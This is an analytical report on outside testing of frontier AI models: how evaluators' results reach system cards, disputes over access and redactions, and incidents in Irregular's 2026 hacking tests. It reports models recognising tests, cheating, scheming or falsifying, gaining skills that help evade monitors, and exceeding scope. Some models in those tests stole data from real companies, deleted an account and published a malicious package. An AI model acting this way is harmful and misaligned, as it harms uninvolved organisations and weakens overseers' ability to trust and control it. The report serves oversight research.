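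A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo Research found statements in Astra's reasoning that it was undergoing an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the high setting. Because Astra showed this awareness so often and Apollo had so little time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. The finding of only 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs is therefore much less reassuring.

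Models can pick up a lot from their surroundings. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an open-source agent in an isolated test environment had worked out the name of the organisation and the identity of one of the people running it, despite the institute's first countermeasures. Recognising a test can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. Astra often considered that UK AISI's supply-chain simulation might be fake, and sometimes spotted real errors in it. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly worked out that the targets were imaginary, the result would be much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. That explanation would still offer limited reassurance, because in earlier incidents other developers' models wrongly decided that real systems were simulated and then attacked them.

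OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by replaying 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model. In this more natural setting, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs. OpenAI's monitor found no cases in its most serious category, bad behaviour that forms part of a broader plan. Even if the monitor missed nothing, finding no cases in that many runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 18,000, which could still mean regular cases in a product with millions of users.

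Because Sol cheated openly and OpenAI caught and reported it, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. METR wrote that it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehavior, and a traditional test before release does not provide that access.

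## How outside results reach system cards and governments

### From the evaluator to the card

Developers usually publish outside results in their own system cards, so they control where the results appear and what surrounds them. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes each outside test in the third person, with phrases such as "UK AISI found" and "Apollo believes", but does not say who drafted these passages or who had the final say over the wording. The evaluators probably had some influence over the text, because some passages contain reservations that a developer would have little reason to volunteer. UK AISI, for example, "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model", meaning how easily a monitor could catch it misbehaving. OpenAI can still revise the card at any time, though none of the changes it logged in September concerned an outside evaluator's results.

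Where a finding appears in a system card matters as well as how it is worded. In the seven-point overview that opens the card, OpenAI names no outside evaluator and says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's finding that Astra attacked out-of-scope software projects comes much later, in the alignment chapter, and includes no figure for Sol. UK AISI's comparison of the two models came out later that month and showed that Astra had carried out such attacks far more often than Sol. UK AISI may not have had the comparison ready in time for the card, since it was still running follow-up experiments. Even so, nobody reading the card at release could have known that an outside test ranked the two models in the opposite order to OpenAI's overview.

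Evaluators can partly remedy this by publishing their results separately. Irregular published its own account of its Astra tests, and the main result matches the one in OpenAI's card: Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. When both documents are public, a developer can't quietly change a number. The evaluator can also choose what to emphasize, and its caveats have a better chance of reaching the press. After UK AISI published its cyber results for GPT-5.5, Digital Watch repeated the institute's warning that the results did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get from the model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that the model's small lead over Mythos Preview was within the margin of error.

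System cards describe some evaluators' methods in more detail than others'. For Apollo Research and UK AISI, OpenAI gives the number of runs behind the main results. For Irregular, it reports that Astra solved 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, but not how many attempts Astra had at each scenario. The 9-of-10 result is hard to interpret without that number, because more attempts make at least one success more likely.

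The virology scores in the same card show how much a line explaining the scoring method can matter. Astra's score ranges from about 56% to 63%, mostly depending on how refusals are treated. SecureBio reports 57.8% on its Virology Capabilities Test, leaving out the questions Astra refused to answer. OpenAI also ran 322 virology questions from SecureBio, probably the same test, and Astra scored 55.78% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.11% with them counted as right. The difference implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions. Leaving those out would give a score of about 60% on OpenAI's run.

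### Comparing the cards

OpenAI and Anthropic give outside evaluators very different amounts of space. OpenAI's Astra card has separate passages on five named evaluators, most of them with several figures. In the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives METR one sentence, saying that its testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". That rules out open disagreement, but readers can't tell from it how strong METR's evidence was or whether METR would have worded the conclusion the same way.

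The introductory section on external testing in the Claude Opus 5 system card is at most a page long. The section on red-teaming with US CAISI in Anthropic's November 2025 card for Opus 4.5 was about as short. A short section is less of a problem if the evaluator publishes its own summary, as METR did for Claude Opus 5.5, or if the developer sets out the evidence in a separate risk report.

Google did worse than both companies in the 2025 comparison against the STREAM criteria, but those criteria cover the reporting of biological and chemical benchmarks in general, not just outside testing.

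A dash marks missing information. "Not stated" means that the developer's passage on the test leaves the point out.

| Card | Outside evaluator | Version tested | Time allowed | Figures in the card | Evaluator also published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | UK AISI | Not stated | "Limited", no length given | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Near-final | Three days | Yes | – |
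| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Pre-release version, version trained not to refuse, two versions with safeguards | Not stated | Yes | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Version with safeguards on | Not stated | Yes | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four unnamed red-teaming firms | Version with safeguards, plus feedback on what blocked each attempt | Not stated | No | – |
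| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | UK AISI | Could not verify the final safeguards | – | – | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Irregular, SecureBio, US CAISI | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | METR | – | – | None in the summary | – |

The set of evaluators also changed between OpenAI's two cards. The GPT-5.5 card has separate sections on cyber testing by Irregular, US CAISI and UK AISI. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cyber ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, but Irregular is the only outside evaluator with a cyber section in Astra's card. UK AISI appears under alignment and monitorability, and US CAISI has no section. Either institute may still have tested Astra's cyber skills, and OpenAI mentions that UK AISI intends to monitor the model's reasoning "during cyber evaluations". But the only public evidence on Astra's cyber ability from outside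 OpenAI came from Irregular, a few weeks after the firm's test environments had failed.

### What the government institutes do

In September 2025, OpenAI published an account of its work with US CAISI and UK AISI, in which it described itself as one of the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with them. By then, US CAISI had been measuring the cyber, chemical, biological and other national security-related capabilities of OpenAI's models for more than a year. In July 2025, OpenAI and US CAISI extended the work to the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf.

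US CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and then impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. The team used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

UK AISI's work on biological misuse needed much deeper access. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, model versions without some of their guardrails, the reasoning of the monitoring models, and OpenAI's internal policy on what counted as misuse. OpenAI also turned off individual protections during testing and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on UK AISI's findings.

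A real attacker would have none of UK AISI's advantages, such as reading the policy, seeing the monitor's reasoning and testing without risking a ban. Some of the flaws UK AISI found might therefore have been very hard for anyone else to find, so they are a poor guide to how often the product would fail in practice. The same advantages make a failure to break in more reassuring, because most criminals would have a much worse chance of succeeding.

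When the evaluator is a government institute, the government learns the results without waiting for a system card. OpenAI says one purpose of the agreements is for its partners to learn the state of the technology first-hand and use that experience to develop good practice. The government may therefore know more than the institute publishes.

The institutes' work in 2026 was broader. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 for cyber ability and Astra for alignment and monitorability. US CAISI tested GPT-5.5 for biology and cyber ability. Participation remained voluntary, and some practical terms were still unsettled that summer. After incidents in tests by UK AISI and Irregular, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and how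 quickly the parties notify each other. UK AISI had discovered its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI may already have had rules on some of these matters, but it evidently considered them inadequate.

Neither institute appears to have the power to delay a release under these agreements. OpenAI mentions no such power in its account of them, and it released GPT-5.5 even though UK AISI had not been able to verify the final safeguards, which is good evidence that UK AISI lacks this power. OpenAI also made the formal decision on Astra itself. It wrote an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership judged the protections sufficient for launch.

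An institute might still have some informal influence, since few companies would want to release a model over a government body's public objection. But the institute would have to finish its tests in time and be willing to object publicly. Transformer argues that relying on a developer's word may have been acceptable in 2023 but no longer is, given the risks models now pose to national security.

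### Whether an evaluator's name adds assurance

A developer that names an outside evaluator in its system card invites readers to trust the card more. That trust is justified to the extent that the evaluator tested something close to the released model, the test covered the risk in question, the card reports the result fully, and a bad result could have changed what the developer did. These conditions don't all have to hold perfectly, but a serious failure in any one of them can leave readers with little reason for the added trust.

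How closely the tested version must match the released one depends on the test. If an early version can break into a simulated network, the final one probably can too. An early failure is less informative, because further training often adds ability. A later version of Mythos Preview, for example, completed a cyber range that the earlier version had failed to complete. Safeguard tests are the most sensitive to changes, since altering a single filter can open a gap, so it mattered a lot that UK AISI couldn't check GPT-5.5's final configuration. Transformer reports OpenAI's claim that this configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The claim may well be true, but UK AISI's earlier work can't support it.

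Products also change after release. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and handle long series of tasks. In OpenAI's tests, dots went moderately beyond the intended scope in 8.6% of samples with five other tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI found no severe breaches. Apollo and UK AISI tested Astra before dots launched, so their results may not apply to an agent that works for days and moves between unrelated jobs.

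Outside testing can be limited even when a system card lists many evaluators. In the Astra card, the chapter on whether the model could speed up AI research contains only OpenAI's own tests. UK AISI tested monitorability, but incompletely, by measuring two abilities that would help a model avoid its monitors. The first was solving mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning. Astra succeeded half the time on problems that take a human about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The second ability was controlling the form of its written reasoning on request, which Astra did in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%.

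UK AISI did not manage to test Astra's monitorability on tasks in which the model acts over many steps, so it could not establish whether Astra would get past a monitor. OpenAI tested that itself. UK AISI's result therefore supports OpenAI's warning that Astra has become harder to monitor, but does not independently confirm how much harder.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a system card includes everything that external testers found. OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreaks that met its severity criteria, which include how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much of the model's ability survives it. Readers can't tell from the card whether the firms found weaker jailbreaks or none at all, and they can't look up the firms' own accounts because OpenAI does not name the firms.

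An outside figure is more useful when it is unflattering. In OpenAI's own test, 99.8% of Astra's answers to the most severe biological prompts were safe. SecureBio found that the version with safeguards refused only 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. Part of the gap is probably a disagreement about which requests are dangerous, since SecureBio wrote its own list. SecureBio also warned, in its earlier assessment of Sol, that answers other than refusals can vary a good deal in risk. The lower figure therefore doesn't prove that Astra's safeguards fail one time in six, but readers can learn from it that informed people outside OpenAI would draw the line elsewhere, which they couldn't have learned from OpenAI's own score.

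Showing that a result could have affected the decision is even harder. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyber only if it can attack well-protected, or "hardened", systems without human help. Irregular reported that Astra was much more capable than Sol and that Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

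The evidence on hardened targets came from OpenAI's own experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, supervising the work without offering ideas. Astra broke into a test build after 29 hours and into the official release after another 12. In a separate test, it gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular's results alone would probably not have justified the Critical rating. The developer's own tests were more alarming, which shows that internal testing doesn't always favour release.

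### What outside results have changed

The best-documented changes are to safeguards. UK AISI's reports in 2025 led OpenAI to fix parts of its products, correct how it enforced its policies and retrain some classifiers (the filters that detect dangerous content). Some flaws were in the product's configuration and had let harmful inputs and outputs through without triggering moderation. US CAISI's findings also led to a fix, but after users already had the product. UK AISI later found a weakness in GPT-5.5 that prompted OpenAI to change the safeguards before launch, though only OpenAI could confirm the result.

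Problems during tests have also changed a developer's assessment of its models' risk. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, which presumably include the incidents in Irregular's environments. No evaluator had set out to measure this behavior. Anthropic still released the models.

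Some findings have no visible outcome. While testing Astra, UK AISI noticed that summaries of the model's reasoning were often missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyber tasks. It warned that this could undermine monitoring if it continued after release. OpenAI published the warning but did not say whether it had fixed the problem. By contrast, Irregular is reporting the software flaws that Astra found during testing to the software's makers, who may change their products as a result, whether or not OpenAI changes Astra.

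OpenAI does not report a delayed release in any of its cases. It ran the 2025 campaign with UK AISI through the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and deliberately did not tie the work to either. Such delays would be easy to miss, because a company that holds back an unannounced model for a week to repair a filter has no reason to tell anyone. Outside testers may therefore have affected release timing more than the public can see.

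## Access, independence and the right to publish

### Three conditions

Even careful outside work is hard to rely on if the evaluator saw too little, depended too much on the developer, or could not tell anyone what it found. These are separate conditions. Access includes the models, documents, data and staff available to the evaluator. Independence depends on who selects, pays and can dismiss the evaluator. The right to publish depends on who can delay the findings, remove information from them or veto their publication.

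An assessor can have excellent access and little independence. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It removed some passages from the public version but showed all of them to METR and to its own Stress-Testing Team. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker from Anthropic says the internal team wrote a critique that disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. The team may well have been right, but its members were judging their own employer.

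A researcher who tests only released models needs nobody's permission to publish, but she can miss what is happening inside the company. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone are compatible with steady progress and a single jump at Claude Mythos. A general acceleration appears only when the company's unreleased models are included.

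METR's 2023 pilots combined early access to a model with no right to publish, because of the non-disclosure agreement.

An evaluator can be financially independent of a developer and still depend on it for access. The speaker from Anthropic called METR a nonprofit with no financial relationship to the company. METR took no fees from Anthropic, though it did receive free tokens, and Anthropic still decided whether to invite it. Even UK AISI, which is publicly funded, depends on developers for access.

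### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that developers host embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside the company with continuing access to its systems instead of testing one model for a few days. He said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

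In private negotiations, however, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, according to two people whom Reuters cites in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, one person said.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its discussions. In its current talks, evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

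Neither reply contradicts the sources outright. Anthropic was describing its current conversations, which had changed that week. And a developer that decides which facts are confidential has a great deal of control over a text, even if it doesn't approve the full version.

Reuters also saw a type of contract that developers already use with some evaluators, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but they are harder to justify in a safety assessment, where the same fact can be both a trade secret and the main evidence of a risk. For example, an evaluator might find that a new training method, which could be valuable to a competitor, has made a model much better at hiding its mistakes. If the evaluator has to leave out the method, readers get a warning without an explanation of the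 cause.

The developers worried mainly that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to a rival. According to one of the people who spoke to Reuters, two precautions were under discussion: having the developer's employees observe the evaluators as they worked, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Both precautions would make the evaluators less useful. Employees are less likely to mention a problem when a colleague is watching the conversation. The harm from exclusivity depends on whether it would apply to individuals or to whole organisations. METR could send different people to different companies, but if one contract bound all of METR, the other developers would lose the best-known evaluator of autonomy, and nobody at METR could compare the companies.

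In September more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access to the developers and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and that redactions and limits on access be disclosed, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Developers could still redact assessments under these terms, but readers would know where the evaluator's access ended and whether anything had been removed.

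### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its own scheme the next day. At the first tier, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this tier, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after its current review. At the second tier, an evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluator can challenge them in public. The third tier has similar publication rights and adds access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk staff.

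METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Such sharing could matter as much as the computers, because an outsider often doesn't know which documents to ask for.

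Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

Accounts differ on how Anthropic treats customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the model's internal design). CNA reports that METR cannot access any of these, while UA.News describes them as grounds for redaction. An earlier version of the Reuters story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, also describes them as grounds for redaction, but mentions only "certain" details of the architecture. Anthropic may be applying both restrictions to the same material.

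Which account is right matters because an evaluator who has seen a fact but cannot publish it can still consider it and warn readers that something important is missing, while an evaluator who never saw it may not know that it matters. If architecture is wholly off limits, for example, METR could struggle to judge whether a new design will make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

The table compares METR's proposal with Anthropic's terms and with what OpenAI has said it wants. A dash marks missing information.

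| Issue | METR's proposal | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's stated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Private interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | – |
| Publication | Timely | No veto for Anthropic | Assessors control their findings; OpenAI seeks no approval of the full text |
| Redactions | Openness about them | Narrow categories, which METR can challenge publicly | OpenAI removes confidential information; evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions |
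| Limits on access | Openness about them | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture off limits, in CNA's account | Both sides agree on scope and access before testing |

METR got much of what it asked for from Anthropic. The clearest gap is in the interviews. Anthropic encouraged employees to talk but did not guarantee that their answers would be kept from their managers.

OpenAI has also promised to bring in embedded evaluators, but by mid-October it had not yet announced a team with premises and access like METR's at Anthropic. It had let METR and Redwood Research in for particular jobs, including the three-week exercise against its monitoring systems. Those visits gave outsiders a close look at specific problems, but an embedded evaluator would also be there before anyone had noticed a problem.

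Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, before the two had agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report.

### What METR could see and say

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work on different terms at different times. For the 2025 sabotage report, METR could request information directly from many parts of the company. Anthropic also asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic had removed text that it expected to increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text that would not have benefited the public enough to justify publishing it. METR disagreed on some details but accepted that the risk of sabotage was very low.

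Readers could check a good deal of that review themselves because, as METR noted, much of the evidence Anthropic cited was in its public report. METR also acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have been robust against a developer that tried to game the review. An evaluator with wide access can still depend on the honesty of the people who provide it.

The next review, in March 2026, covered a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, as well as a draft of the internal team's critique. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

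In May, METR (2026) published a much less favorable review of what Anthropic's February risk report said about the automation of AI research. It judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording and framing of the questions, and earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

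METR's access for the May review was incomplete. Anthropic's case depended heavily on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, and it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the evidence out of the report. It could still tell the public that the argument fell short. For that purpose, freedom to publish was more useful than complete access, because METR could see much of what was wrong from the argument itself.

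METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four-company study that came out the same month, assesses the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. The companies gave METR access to their internal models and let it read the models' written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which nonpublic evidence it could use in public, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. At the top of the published version, METR stated that, except where noted otherwise, no additional redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

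A statement like this takes little effort to write and reveals no secrets, but it lets readers distinguish a report with a few harmless deletions from one that is missing its main evidence.

On 20 October METR completed another review of Anthropic's work, covering the August risk report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised it as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. A developer can tolerate that kind of criticism, so the review is weaker evidence than the May verdict that METR is free to criticise developers.

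### The November assessment

METR's deepest investigation of Anthropic ran for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. METR staff studied data on training, computing power and benchmark scores of unreleased models, as well as forecasts for future models, and interviewed employees. They published their assessment on 5 November, alongside a review of what Anthropic had written on the subject in its August risk report.

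The main estimate was that Anthropic's pace of progress on benchmarks had risen 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded more broadly that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power Anthropic used for training. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Three of the models behind the acceleration, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October, were still unreleased, so no outsider without special access could have included them in an estimate. Thezvi notes that additional internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in a system card for one of Anthropic's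 Haiku models, to about 1.9.

The terms of publication were much less favourable than the terms of access. METR described them in a statement, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* includes in German translation. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

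Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. One of the assessment's most important claims is that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would keep progress from accelerating further. If that is right, the doubling could be an early stage of much faster progress. But thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers cannot judge how thoroughly METR looked for them or how close the judgment was.

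Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He also said the assessment had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it.

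The redactions therefore aren't evidence that Anthropic has broken its October terms, but they do show what those terms would need to change. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. That is much broader than the reported categories of customer data, legal privilege and model architecture. If that list is complete and Anthropic keeps to it, METR's embedded staff should be able to publish much of the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed in November. Their first report on a commercially sensitive subject will help show whether they can.

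### Can an evaluator be independent if the developer chose it?

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But METR is less independent than those inspectors. A bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't dismiss them after a bad report, whereas Anthropic invited METR, and nothing in the reported terms would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

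Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without standards, developers could control the access evaluators depend on, which would give them leverage over what gets reported. This pressure can influence evaluators even when the developer makes no threat. After investigating the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

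The best reply is that Anthropic gave METR far deeper access on the same subject three months after METR's unfavourable verdict in May. At least in that case, the evaluator did not lose access because of its criticism.

The November finding is a weaker reply than it may look, because an evaluator shows its independence most clearly with a finding that the developer has no reason to like, and Anthropic may have had a reason to like this one. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and news that its models were improving twice as fast might have attracted some investors even as it alarmed other people.

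Even if an evaluator has a good record, the question of who should choose evaluators remains. A developer that expected a critical review could invite a different evaluator, or none. The White House accord that leading AI executives signed in September lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Until someone other than the developer can appoint or protect an evaluator, METR's independence will depend largely on its own conduct and on Anthropic's willingness to tolerate that independence.

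### Can six people examine a whole company?

Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. METR's six people would have to read internal reviews, training documents, incident reports and test results while also designing their own evaluations. He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up and to leave something important unread. Anthropic's August risk report alone, which the company wrote for outsiders, runs to 186 pages, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

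Six people can be useful without reading everything, though Krell is right about coverage. If they can choose what to examine and Anthropic can't predict their choices, the company has a reason to keep all its records in order. Employees who talk to them freely can point out problems that the six would never have found in the files. A small group can also study a single question in depth, as METR did in its 11-week assessment.

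If METR's small team reports a serious problem, the number of documents it left unread hardly matters. A report that it found no problem is much weaker evidence, so readers need to know which parts of the company it examined and which it didn't get to. Krell would rather have the arrangement than not, but he regards it as a pilot and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable.

Growth would be difficult because METR has had trouble finding researchers. It employed roughly 30 people in April 2026. A team of six would have taken a fifth of them, and teams of that size at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would have taken 24.

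### Do redactions reduce an assessment to the evaluator's word?

In November, according to the translation on uncutnews.ch, METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, given the stakes. Much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it into an overall picture, and METR's own staff disagreed on some points.

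That uncertainty makes the redactions a bigger problem. A competent evaluator's summary loses little when the evidence points clearly in one direction. But if experts who have seen everything still disagree, other experts might reasonably reach a different conclusion, and the redactions keep them from seeing the evidence.

The result also bears on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands against the policy. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders will have to weigh METR's reading against the company's.

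METR did what it could within the terms. It published a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that this table and other explanations in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He has seen the data, so this is some confirmation, although he speaks for the company under review.

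### Could full publication make things worse?

McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. The details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The second reason deserves to be taken seriously, because if a technique had doubled one company's pace, an assessment that described it could help other developers do the same. Some biological and security findings present a similar problem, because an account of how a safeguard failed can help the next attacker.

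Commercial and safety reasons usually favour removing the same text. A company that cared only about profit would redact methods for making faster progress, and so would a company that cared only about safety. Outsiders can't tell from the redactions which reason prevailed, or whether the company would have made the same choice if secrecy had been bad for business. METR's right to challenge redactions publicly helps when deletions are plainly excessive. It helps less in the hardest cases, because METR found some of the November redactions difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

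Anthropic could keep the unredacted assessment private but let a second evaluator or a government institute read it and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The public would then have two judgements instead of one, and competitors would learn almost nothing new. The second reader would need to come from outside METR, and ideally someone other than Anthropic would choose it.

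Each extra reader is also another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) describes precautions including automatic checks on new logins, alerts that escalate if nobody resolves them within 12 hours, and security tests and audits at least once a year. Even so, attackers stole one of METR's keys to public models in 2026. A second reader with equally good security would add some risk, but far less than publishing the evidence.

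## The Irregular failure of 2026

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems while taking hacking tests that Irregular had built. The models were supposed to attack imaginary companies on a closed network, but the test environment had a live internet connection. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had instructions saying there was no internet access. In one exercise, the imaginary company shared its name with a real one.

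### From the exercise to a real company

Irregular's malicious-employee test used an invented name that matched a real domain. The firm's usual check of the name had missed the domain, which few people knew. Irregular says the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs.

Claude Opus 4.7 left the test environment in four runs. In the run that Anthropic has studied most closely, the model had to break into the imaginary company's chat application and find the name of one user. It took about 1,800 actions against the right target without finding the name. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found the live web application of a real company with nearly the same name. Over roughly the next 150 actions, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, read user data and chat histories, and deleted an account. It stopped only when the application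 no longer responded.

Several things had to go wrong for this to happen. The connection let the model reach the internet, and the shared name gave it a reason to regard the real company as its target. Anthropic's prompt also set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated clearly which systems were in scope.

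The false statement about internet access was itself harmful, because it gave any model that accepted it a reason to treat the websites it reached as part of the simulation. This mattered more for Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described the real internet as an elaborate simulation, than for Opus 4.7, which identified the company as real and attacked it anyway.

### What the models did

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in six runs. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of the runs, which count as one incident. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic considered the most serious damage it had found. The July report does not mention the deleted account, which Anthropic reported in its second review in September.

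Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. According to a document in the exercise, someone at the imaginary company would install a package of that name, which did not yet exist. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register, and it spent much of the run trying to get a phone number, and money to pay for one, before it found a free email service that worked. The package was online for less than an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's live database.

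An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model scanned about 9,000 real targets and broke into one company's system. It eventually recognised the company as real and stopped.

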